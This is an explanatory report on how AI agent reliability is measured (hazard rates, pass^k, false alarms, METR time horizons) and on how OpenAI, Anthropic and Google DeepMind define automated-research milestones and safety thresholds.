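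An agent's risk of failing at any given moment (the hazard) seems to fall as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that gets through the first few minutes has understood the job. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model of failure times in which a shape parameter κ below 1 means a falling hazard. κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This result persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026.

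The inference has a gap, though, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. A curve over many tasks can flatten because the tasks differ, even if the hazard is constant within each one. If an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and twenty hours on the other half, the pooled results give an 80% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, a ratio of 0.14. The long tasks it completes are mostly those with the twenty-hour half-life, and its risk of failing per minute stays the same throughout each task.

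Zhao (2026) proved a general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. With METR's type of curve, a ratio below one quarter is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard inside each task, so the 0.09 for Opus 4.5 doesn't show which of these applies. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the hazard were constant, the task length at which two runs out of two succeed half the time would be 0.5 times the ordinary 50% horizon. In METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate for the strongest models implies about 0.7 times, which suggests that the hazard rises within a task or that task difficulty grows faster than the time people need.

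Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. Evidence of a rising hazard was strongest for five leading models in the older data. In the newer data, that evidence disappeared when the analysis used only tasks on which METR had timed people, excluding those with estimated times. The work is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the derivation, and it depends on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify. It gives good reason to drop the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but it is only weak evidence that they become more likely to fail.

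Part of the departure may come from the curve METR fits. Its formula gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. In March, METR (2026) counted every attempt by the later Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This cut the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both extremes to Opus 4.5 would give a ratio of 0.29, close to Ord's 0.32, although METR doesn't claim that both apply to that model.

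A model's estimated 99% horizon depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. The half-life model gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of four minutes. METR's type of curve, drawn through the same 50% and 80% points, gives about seven seconds, and a Weibull curve through those points gives under three seconds. Hamilton found that the last two types fit the measured data about equally well, and Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR estimates that measuring one directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. A milestone that requires 99% reliability therefore needs its own test, because nobody can derive a 99% horizon from a published 50% or 80% horizon.

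### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Sinha and colleagues studied long tasks with an experiment that needed little planning or knowledge. They gave a language model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its totals right.

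The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. The cause might have been the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier errors, which stayed in the conversation. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to control how many earlier answers were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. The effect makes some sense for a system trained to continue text plausibly, since text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning.

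Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason at length before answering. These models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, over 2,100 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best. Most current agents run on models that reason in this way, so the effect may now be small. But adding up numbers is very different from diagnosing a cluster, where an early misdiagnosis may affect how the agent reads every later log entry. Zhao's 2026 analysis can't detect self-conditioning in METR's data, because METR never tests the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes running shortened versions of one task many times, with and without inserted errors, and cites a 2026 experiment by Thomas Serval among the controlled studies that examine the question directly.

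An easy precaution for an overnight run is to have a fresh copy of the agent review each diagnosis from the raw logs, without the first copy's notes. The fresh copy would not be misled by mistakes in those notes, though two copies of the same model may well miss the same problems.

### Succeeding every time

A 50% success rate can describe very different agents. One might solve half of its tasks on every attempt and never solve the rest, while another has an even chance on every attempt at every task. To tell them apart, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. With eight attempts, the predictable agent scores 50% and the erratic one 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, so it rises with k where pass^k falls.)

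Testers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and calculating what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. If six of eight runs succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 54%.

τ-bench itself simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and uses its software, and the grader compares the database at the end with the correct one. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but the measure has stayed in use. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, also divides pass^k by the single-attempt success rate. The predictable agent scores 100% on that ratio and the erratic one 0.8%.

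Real agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solves about a third, never solves another third, and varies on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at the variable tasks, its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight of eight attempts, would be about 33% across the whole set. Someone who took "50%" to mean even odds on every task would expect 0.4%. A company can benefit from this consistency if it can find out in advance which tasks the agent always solves.

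The researcher with a training run has a different problem, because she faces a new fault each night instead of repeating one task. If the chance of a good night is 79%, the autonomous success rate that OpenAI reported for monitoring, she should expect about six bad nights a month. If the nights are also independent, the chance of 30 good ones in a row is 0.79³⁰, or under 0.1%. An even chance of a month with no bad nights requires a nightly success rate of 97.7%, and a 90% chance requires 99.65%.

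Those figures assume that failures on different nights are independent, so they may be too pessimistic for some users. If the agent fails only on network faults, a cluster with a reliable network could go months without a failure, while one with a poor network might have several a week. Anyone who defines a milestone as a run of successful nights therefore has to specify which clusters the nights come from.

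### Reliability apart from average accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures have serious consequences, and sorts twelve metrics into four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar actions and cost about the same. Robustness is how much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how badly.

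The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One was GAIA, with 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. The other was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench; the study excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and a 20% chance of tool faults.

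Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose a great deal. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when their instructions were reworded. In the overnight run, two researchers who describe a healthy run in different words may therefore get different results from the same agent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke rules markedly less often than earlier ones.

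Some of the slow progress may come from how consistency is scored. Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that always fails a task therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an agent improves from 10% to 50% on a task, its consistency drops from 0.64 to 0, even though anyone would prefer the later agent. This is consistent with the measure's purpose, which is to separate dependability from ability, but it means that average consistency can stay flat over 24 months while agents improve, if many of them reach success rates near 50%. The tests also used only one software setup per task set, and neither set resembles monitoring a cluster.

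Their predictability metrics are most directly useful for overnight work. An agent that reports 79% confidence every evening and succeeds on 79% of nights is perfectly *calibrated*, but the researcher can't tell from this whether tonight's run is more likely to fail than any other. She needs *discrimination*, meaning lower confidence on the nights that go wrong, so that the agent can phone her only on those nights. Recent models had improved in calibration on both task sets. In discrimination, they had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest had become worse.

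### Misses, false alarms and delay

A success rate suits work that ends in a result. For monitoring, plain accuracy is misleading because nothing is wrong at most checks. For example, 10 out of 1,000 checks might coincide with a real fault, and the agent might detect 95% of the faults and raise a false alarm at 5% of the healthy checks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
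| Healthy run | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 16% of the 59 alarms were real. The agent was right on 95% of the checks, but a program that never raised an alarm would have been right on 99%.

With one check every five minutes from 7 p.m. to 9 a.m., a thousand checks cover about six nights, so the agent raises ten alarms a night. If they all ring the researcher's phone, she will get little sleep and may soon stop answering. If the agent acts alone, each false alarm causes a needless restart and loses the work done since the last checkpoint. Catching more of the real faults would barely help, because the false alarms come from the 990 healthy checks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. With only one fault in 1,000 checks, fewer than 2% of the same agent's alarms would be real.

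One remedy is for the agent to act only when two checks in a row show a fault. If its errors at the two checks are independent, false alarms fall from about 50 to between two and three, the agent still detects nine of the ten faults, and 78% of its alarms are real. However, each broken run continues for five more minutes before the agent acts. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because an odd but harmless wobble in the loss may look just as alarming five minutes later.

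How much a miss matters also depends on how long it lasts. If a fault persists, the agent has another chance to catch it at the next check, so a random miss delays detection by only five minutes. A fault of a kind the agent can't recognise goes unnoticed until morning, however often the agent checks. Reliability in a monitoring milestone should therefore be measured per fault rather than per check. The milestone might require the agent to catch 95% of faults within ten minutes, raise no more than one false alarm a week, and leave no fault undetected for more than an hour.

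### Setting the threshold

The required success rate depends on how serious errors are and how much work checking takes. When checking is quick, a low rate can be enough. If a job takes a person four hours and checking the agent's version takes 20 minutes, she can let the agent try first and do the job herself when it fails. Ignoring the cost of running the agent, this saves time on average whenever the agent succeeds more than one time in twelve. A 50% horizon is therefore a useful measure for such work. METR's January note put the requirement at 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard.

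Rabanser and colleagues argue that the requirement should rise with the agent's autonomy, since an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. A little algebra shows how far it should rise. Let q be the chance that the agent's work is wrong, c the cost of a review, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. An error that nobody catches costs L, and one that the reviewer catches costs R to put right. The review saves q × d × (L − R) on average, so the company can do without it when

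q < c / (d × (L − R))

In an invented example based on the overnight run, a review costs $100 of the researcher's time and catches 90% of errors. On a small experiment, a bad restart costs $500 if uncaught and $50 if caught. Review is then worth its cost only if the agent's error rate is above 25%, so an agent that succeeds 79% of the time can run unreviewed. On a large run, those figures are $20,000 and $2,000, the break-even error rate falls to 0.6%, and the agent needs a success rate of 99.4% to run unreviewed. The same agent can therefore meet the milestone for small runs but fall far short of it for large ones.

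The labour needed for repairs also changes as agents improve. METR expects that an AI system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human labour. A reliability threshold based on the labour that repairs took last year may therefore be too low.

A good average can hide rare errors that do far more harm than the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic, and adds recoverability to the properties that testers should measure. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason. Aviation sets a separate target for the worst failures, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A milestone could likewise require 95% success overall and set a separate limit for unrecoverable damage, such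 as one night in 1,000. Showing that an agent meets the second limit takes a long time, because an agent that did such damage on an average of one night in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 nights without any.

Making the error reversible is usually quicker than making the agent more reliable. In the large run, an uncaught bad restart costs $20,000 partly because the agent may overwrite the good checkpoints. If storing them where the agent can't delete them cuts the loss to $3,000, the break-even error rate rises to 11%. The agent then needs to succeed on 89% of nights instead of 99.4%.

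## The milestones AI companies have set themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published milestones for automated research, and none of the main ones comes with a required success rate. Some are targets for systems the company wants to build by a certain date. Others are safety thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has promised to take precautions. A company gains from announcing that it has met a target, whereas crossing a safety threshold brings expense and delay. Vague wording therefore makes it easy for a company to claim it has met a target before it has, and to acknowledge crossing a threshold too late.

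### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, eWeek reported, citing Engadget. Some coverage called the later system a "legitimate AI researcher". Neither label specifies what the system must do. An intern's work, for example, can range from tidying data to running a whole experiment.

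In a later interview, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the intern as "a system that you can delegate tasks to" and added that each task would take a person a few days. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

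The September definition is narrower than Pachocki's. People who delegate a few days' work normally expect to leave it alone until it is finished, but "under human direction" allows them to check in every morning and change the plan. "Well-defined" means the workflow starts after somebody has turned a vague question into a clear task, which can be the hardest part of research. "Including" requires some of the tasks to take days but doesn't specify how many, so a system that completed fifty one-hour tasks and a single three-day one could arguably qualify.

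The overnight training run fits this definition well, because the researcher describes a healthy run and sets limits before she goes home. But the definition would also cover an agent that needed her help at 2 a.m.

By March 2028, OpenAI wants to have an "automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In the interview, Pachocki described a much broader system of many agents that could independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and even in economics and politics. He compared it to a research lab in a data centre, with people still in charge and setting the goals. A system that could improve language models but was no good at chemistry would meet OpenAI's description but not Pachocki's, so anyone judging the claim in 2028 will first have to choose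 between them.

Pachocki has also distinguished the intern from the researcher by how long each can work mostly autonomously. Duration can be measured, but it could mean either how long the system runs or how long its task would take a person. An agent that waits two weeks for a training run to finish has run unattended for two weeks but may have done only an hour of human work. "Mostly autonomously" is also imprecise. An agent that needs one correction a day on a twenty-day project works alone nearly all the time, but a person may have made twenty of the important decisions.

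### OpenAI's safety levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. It defines two levels of capability for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against the same researchers' 2024 baseline. It reaches *Critical* if it can carry out "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough for *Critical*. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

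These levels date from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. No replacement seems to have appeared since.

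An AI system can reach the High level without automating any workflow from end to end. The imagined assistant works for a researcher who still directs the project and may do part of every task. The level includes a loose standard of reliability, because nobody would call an engineer highly performant if their work needed constant repair. Fixing the baseline at 2024 keeps the standard from rising as people get used to better tools. But the baseline gets harder to apply each year, since memories fade and newer staff weren't at OpenAI in 2024.

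OpenAI's example for the lagging indicator of Critical is the step from its model o1 to o3, compressed to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. It is hard to apply this measure without a clear definition of a generation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later, on 18 November. That is a little over half of the 20 weeks if GPT-6.2 Astra counts as a new generation, but it may only be a refinement, in which case no generation has passed. Release dates are also a poor guide to development time, because a company can develop several models at once.

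The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is even vaguer. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, points out that models already surpass people at some narrow research tasks and that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing such models from a superhuman research scientist. The objection is fair, because a scientist chooses questions, designs experiments and judges surprising results, and a system could be superhuman at one of these and poor at the rest.

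The post also notes that in the safety document for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator, and it argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has reached the threshold. Independent judgment would matter most for the Critical threshold, because OpenAI has committed to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The High threshold requires only stronger security controls.

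### A survey question modelled on the High level

OpenAI's November 2026 report included an internal survey in which the company asked researchers something close to whether its models have reached the High level. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model.

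The second option is a good reconstruction of the standard. A researcher with a 2024 model has roughly her 2024 tools, and the engineer is the assistant described in the High level. If she gets more done with the newest model than with the 2024 model and the engineer, the newest model's impact on her work is at least High.

The survey asked what researchers prefer, however, while High is about impact. A researcher might choose a model because it is available at any hour, needs no induction and can work on several tasks at once, even if the engineer would have helped her produce better research. In Infobae's wording of the question, the engineer is also mid-career but not necessarily "highly performant". Having only 28 respondents is a smaller problem than it looks. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all researchers who prefer the model would run from about 82%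 to almost 100%, though this interval means little if the respondents were mostly enthusiasts.

Another question in the same report points to a smaller effect. OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without them, so the agents add about two-thirds of a colleague per remaining person. High requires a whole engineer per person. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, since losing four teammates is disruptive in ways that going without an assistant isn't, and people may have imagined different tools as the alternative to frontier agents. Still, a large majority can prefer the model even if it isn't much better.

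METR reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. A trial would provide better evidence than a survey. OpenAI could give some researchers an engineer and a 2024 model for a month, give others the newest model, and have people who don't know which group did what compare the results.

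### Anthropic's thresholds, from a junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic's safety thresholds have changed more than OpenAI's. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In 2024 the company tested its models' autonomy on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The higher level is the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling means growth in computing power after allowing for more efficient algorithms.

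The junior researcher standard was demanding in some respects. An AI had to do the job "fully", which excludes human help, and the job includes whatever a new employee does over months, such as learning an unfamiliar codebase and finding out whom to ask. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the junior researcher standard.

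Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets a single threshold for automated research. It is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons likely to involve automated research.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, so that one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and doubling the rate raises it to 81-fold.

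The new rate has to be double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate that lasted for at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. The definition covers a doubling that Anthropic "observes or expects", so it can apply before the doubling has happened.

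Some readers took version 3.0's wording about compressing two years of progress into one to mean doubling researchers' productivity, a reading Anthropic ruled out in version 3.1. Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling productivity. Suppose the pace is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the same chips, doubling the labour raises the pace by only 41%. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would take 25 times the labour. On this rough model, OpenAI's High level, which is one capable assistant for every researcher, comes well before Anthropic's dramatic acceleration, and OpenAI's Critical level comes long after it. If the pace of progress doubled every six months, it would take about eight months to get from Anthropic's twofold threshold to OpenAI's fivefold one.

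Anthropic's threshold now refers to the entire research staff instead of a junior researcher, which leaves a wide gap below it. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. One part of its policy already works somewhat like this, as regular risk reports must cover any internal model that the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This condition depends on what the company does with a model, which is much easier to establish than what the model could do.

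Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences at Anthropic than at OpenAI. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

### Google DeepMind and the cost of replacement

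The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers both the replacement of researchers and the speed of AI development. Its automation level applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. Its acceleration level applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.

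"Any team" can mean every team or at least one. If it means at least one, a model that replaced a small group whose work is unusually routine would meet the level, perhaps years before it could replace the others. "Substantially" is not quantified, so Anthropic's doubling is easier to check.

The cost conditions differ too. If a team costs $10 million a year, an AI system that does the same work for $40 million satisfies Anthropic's condition and presumably fails Google DeepMind's. If the price of running the system halved every year, it would fall from five times the human cost to equal cost in about 2.3 years, even if the system's abilities didn't change. A cost condition therefore makes the date of the milestone depend partly on the price of chips, but it makes sense for a threshold about large-scale effects, since nobody will run thousands of AI researchers at a hundred times the price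 of people.

### Replacing people or speeding up progress

Anthropic and OpenAI both now put more weight on how much AI speeds up research, although neither has entirely stopped using the replacement of researchers as a milestone. OpenAI's 2025 framework separated self-improvement from an older category called model autonomy, on the grounds that a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is a risk of its own. Anthropic argues that faster AI research could lead to every other threat it worries about, from new weapons to sudden shifts in the balance of power. If the danger is speed, whether AI has replaced junior researchers is only indirect evidence of it.

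Replacement wording can also miss the danger altogether. The ten-hour job described earlier goes ten times faster with AI, yet no one has been replaced. METR made a similar objection to Anthropic's risk report, which had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research is fully automated. (METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, on the strength of other evidence.)

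Evaluators can test a milestone worded as replacement before the company relies on the model, by giving it a junior researcher's assignments and finding weaknesses one task at a time. They can detect acceleration only after it has begun, and it takes time to distinguish from noise. Suppose a capability index normally rises 12 points a year, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. After three months at double speed, the index is 3 points higher than it would have been, which is about the size of the error in comparing two measurements. The difference is about twice that error after six months and about four times after a year. The company may therefore have had most of a year of doubled progress before the evidence is convincing.

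Other changes can imitate acceleration or hide it. A new data centre can speed up progress with no help from AI researchers. A company with highly automated research could also miss the required pace because of its own precautions. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, and its Critical example allows only four weeks for a whole generation.

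Anthropic and Google DeepMind use both kinds of wording, which covers some of these gaps. But their thresholds concern whole teams or the whole field, so they can't be used to date the automation of a single workflow. An agent could take over every overnight training run at a company without replacing a full team of researchers or noticeably changing the pace of progress. Only OpenAI's intern milestone is small enough to apply to such a job, and its definition still allows a researcher to help during the night.

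| Milestone | Steps that count | Human help allowed | Reliability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern (target for September 2026) | Well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled person a few days | Direction, with no limit on interventions | Not stated |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher (target for March 2028) | Research that advances deep learning and alignment; much wider in Pachocki's account | Supervision; people set the goals | Not stated |
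| OpenAI's High level | None in particular; the test is the effect on each researcher's work | Any | Implied by comparison with a highly performant engineer |
| OpenAI's Critical level | All AI research and development, shown by a superhuman research agent or a fivefold pace | None, if "fully automated" is taken literally | Superhuman, or a pace kept up for several months |
| Anthropic's AI R&D-4 (March 2025 to February 2026) | The whole job of an entry-level, remote researcher | None within the job | Implied by comparison with a junior employee |
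| Anthropic's full substitution (current) | The work of all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | None from those staff | Implied by comparison with the existing staff |
| Anthropic's dramatic acceleration (current) | None in particular; the test is double the rate of progress | Any | None for single tasks; the baseline rate must have lasted three model generations |
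| Google DeepMind's automation level (September 2025) | The work of any team improving AI, at comparable cost | None within the team's work | Implied by comparison with the team |
| Google DeepMind's acceleration level (September 2025) | None in particular; the test is progress substantially above historical rates | Any | Not stated |

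## What controlled tests show

Most company milestones don't include a required success rate, so judging them takes outside evidence, some of which comes from controlled tests. Before the agent starts, the testers decide on the task, the permitted help and the *grader*, the person, program or AI model that decides whether the work is correct. The results depend heavily on the kind of task. The best agents now seem to succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that a program can grade and that would take a skilled person days. They have done much worse on whole research projects.

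### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly, and none could meaningfully compare a model as weak as GPT-2 with one as strong as Claude 3.7. METR put both on a single scale by using the time people take to complete tasks.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or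 the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

Each agent then makes six attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that β averaged roughly 0.6 on the original suite, so each doubling of a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The table shows what the curve predicts for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours.

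| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. With β at 0.6, this is 2.3 halvings below the 50% horizon, or about a fifth of it, which would be 48 minutes for this agent. An earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% ones.

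A horizon is therefore a point on a fitted curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as the longest task a model can complete, but the agent in the table completes almost a quarter of its 16-hour tasks and fails one in twelve of its 15-minute tasks.

The curve is useful only if task length predicts success. When METR applied the method to other benchmarks, it excluded from the main analysis any benchmark where β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At that value, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of about five minutes, so the four-hour figure would describe very little of what the agent can do.

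Small numbers of tasks can also distort the fit. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique, the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell, held only 14 samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% (±15 percentage points) of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down.

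### What the human times leave out

METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires come to each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is roughly what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate reported in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At that extreme, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes such a person one hour.

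Counting only successful attempts also introduces an error in the other direction. The average leaves out people who struggle for ten hours and give up, which could make hard tasks look shorter than they are. About half of METR's human attempts at tasks of an hour and a half failed.

Work that lasts many hours can consist of many short tasks. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Much of the overnight training run is similar, since checking it every five minutes for 14 hours takes 168 short checks that hardly depend on one another. The diagnosis and the restart do depend on what came before, and they might take an engineer an hour or two. An agent can therefore look after the run without a 14-hour time horizon, although it does need the reliability discussed earlier.

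### The latest values

When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its time horizon estimates changed even though the models had not. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to three and a half hours, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Comparisons between models on the same suite are therefore more reliable than any single figure in hours.

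For public models in February and March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours (range 5 to 61 hours) and the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR judged that the companies' internal models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of three to four hours. The public models' 50% horizon was about eight times their 80% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46, so their success rate declined more gradually as tasks got longer than it did for the earlier models.

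On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Finding the point where an agent fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and METR's suite was running out of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this had already happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR urged people to take the warnings about noise in this estimate seriously.

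A hypothetical example shows how imprecise time-horizon estimates become beyond the length of the longest tasks in a suite. Suppose the longest tasks are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and β is fixed at 0.6. If an agent solves 14 of them, the curve reaches 50% at about 43 hours; if it solves 16, that rises to about 79 hours. Solving two more tasks nearly doubles the estimated horizon, and both estimates are extrapolated from tasks of 16 hours or less.

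METR has since extended the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on public models on 20 November. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer to finish, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a story in *MIT Technology Review*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

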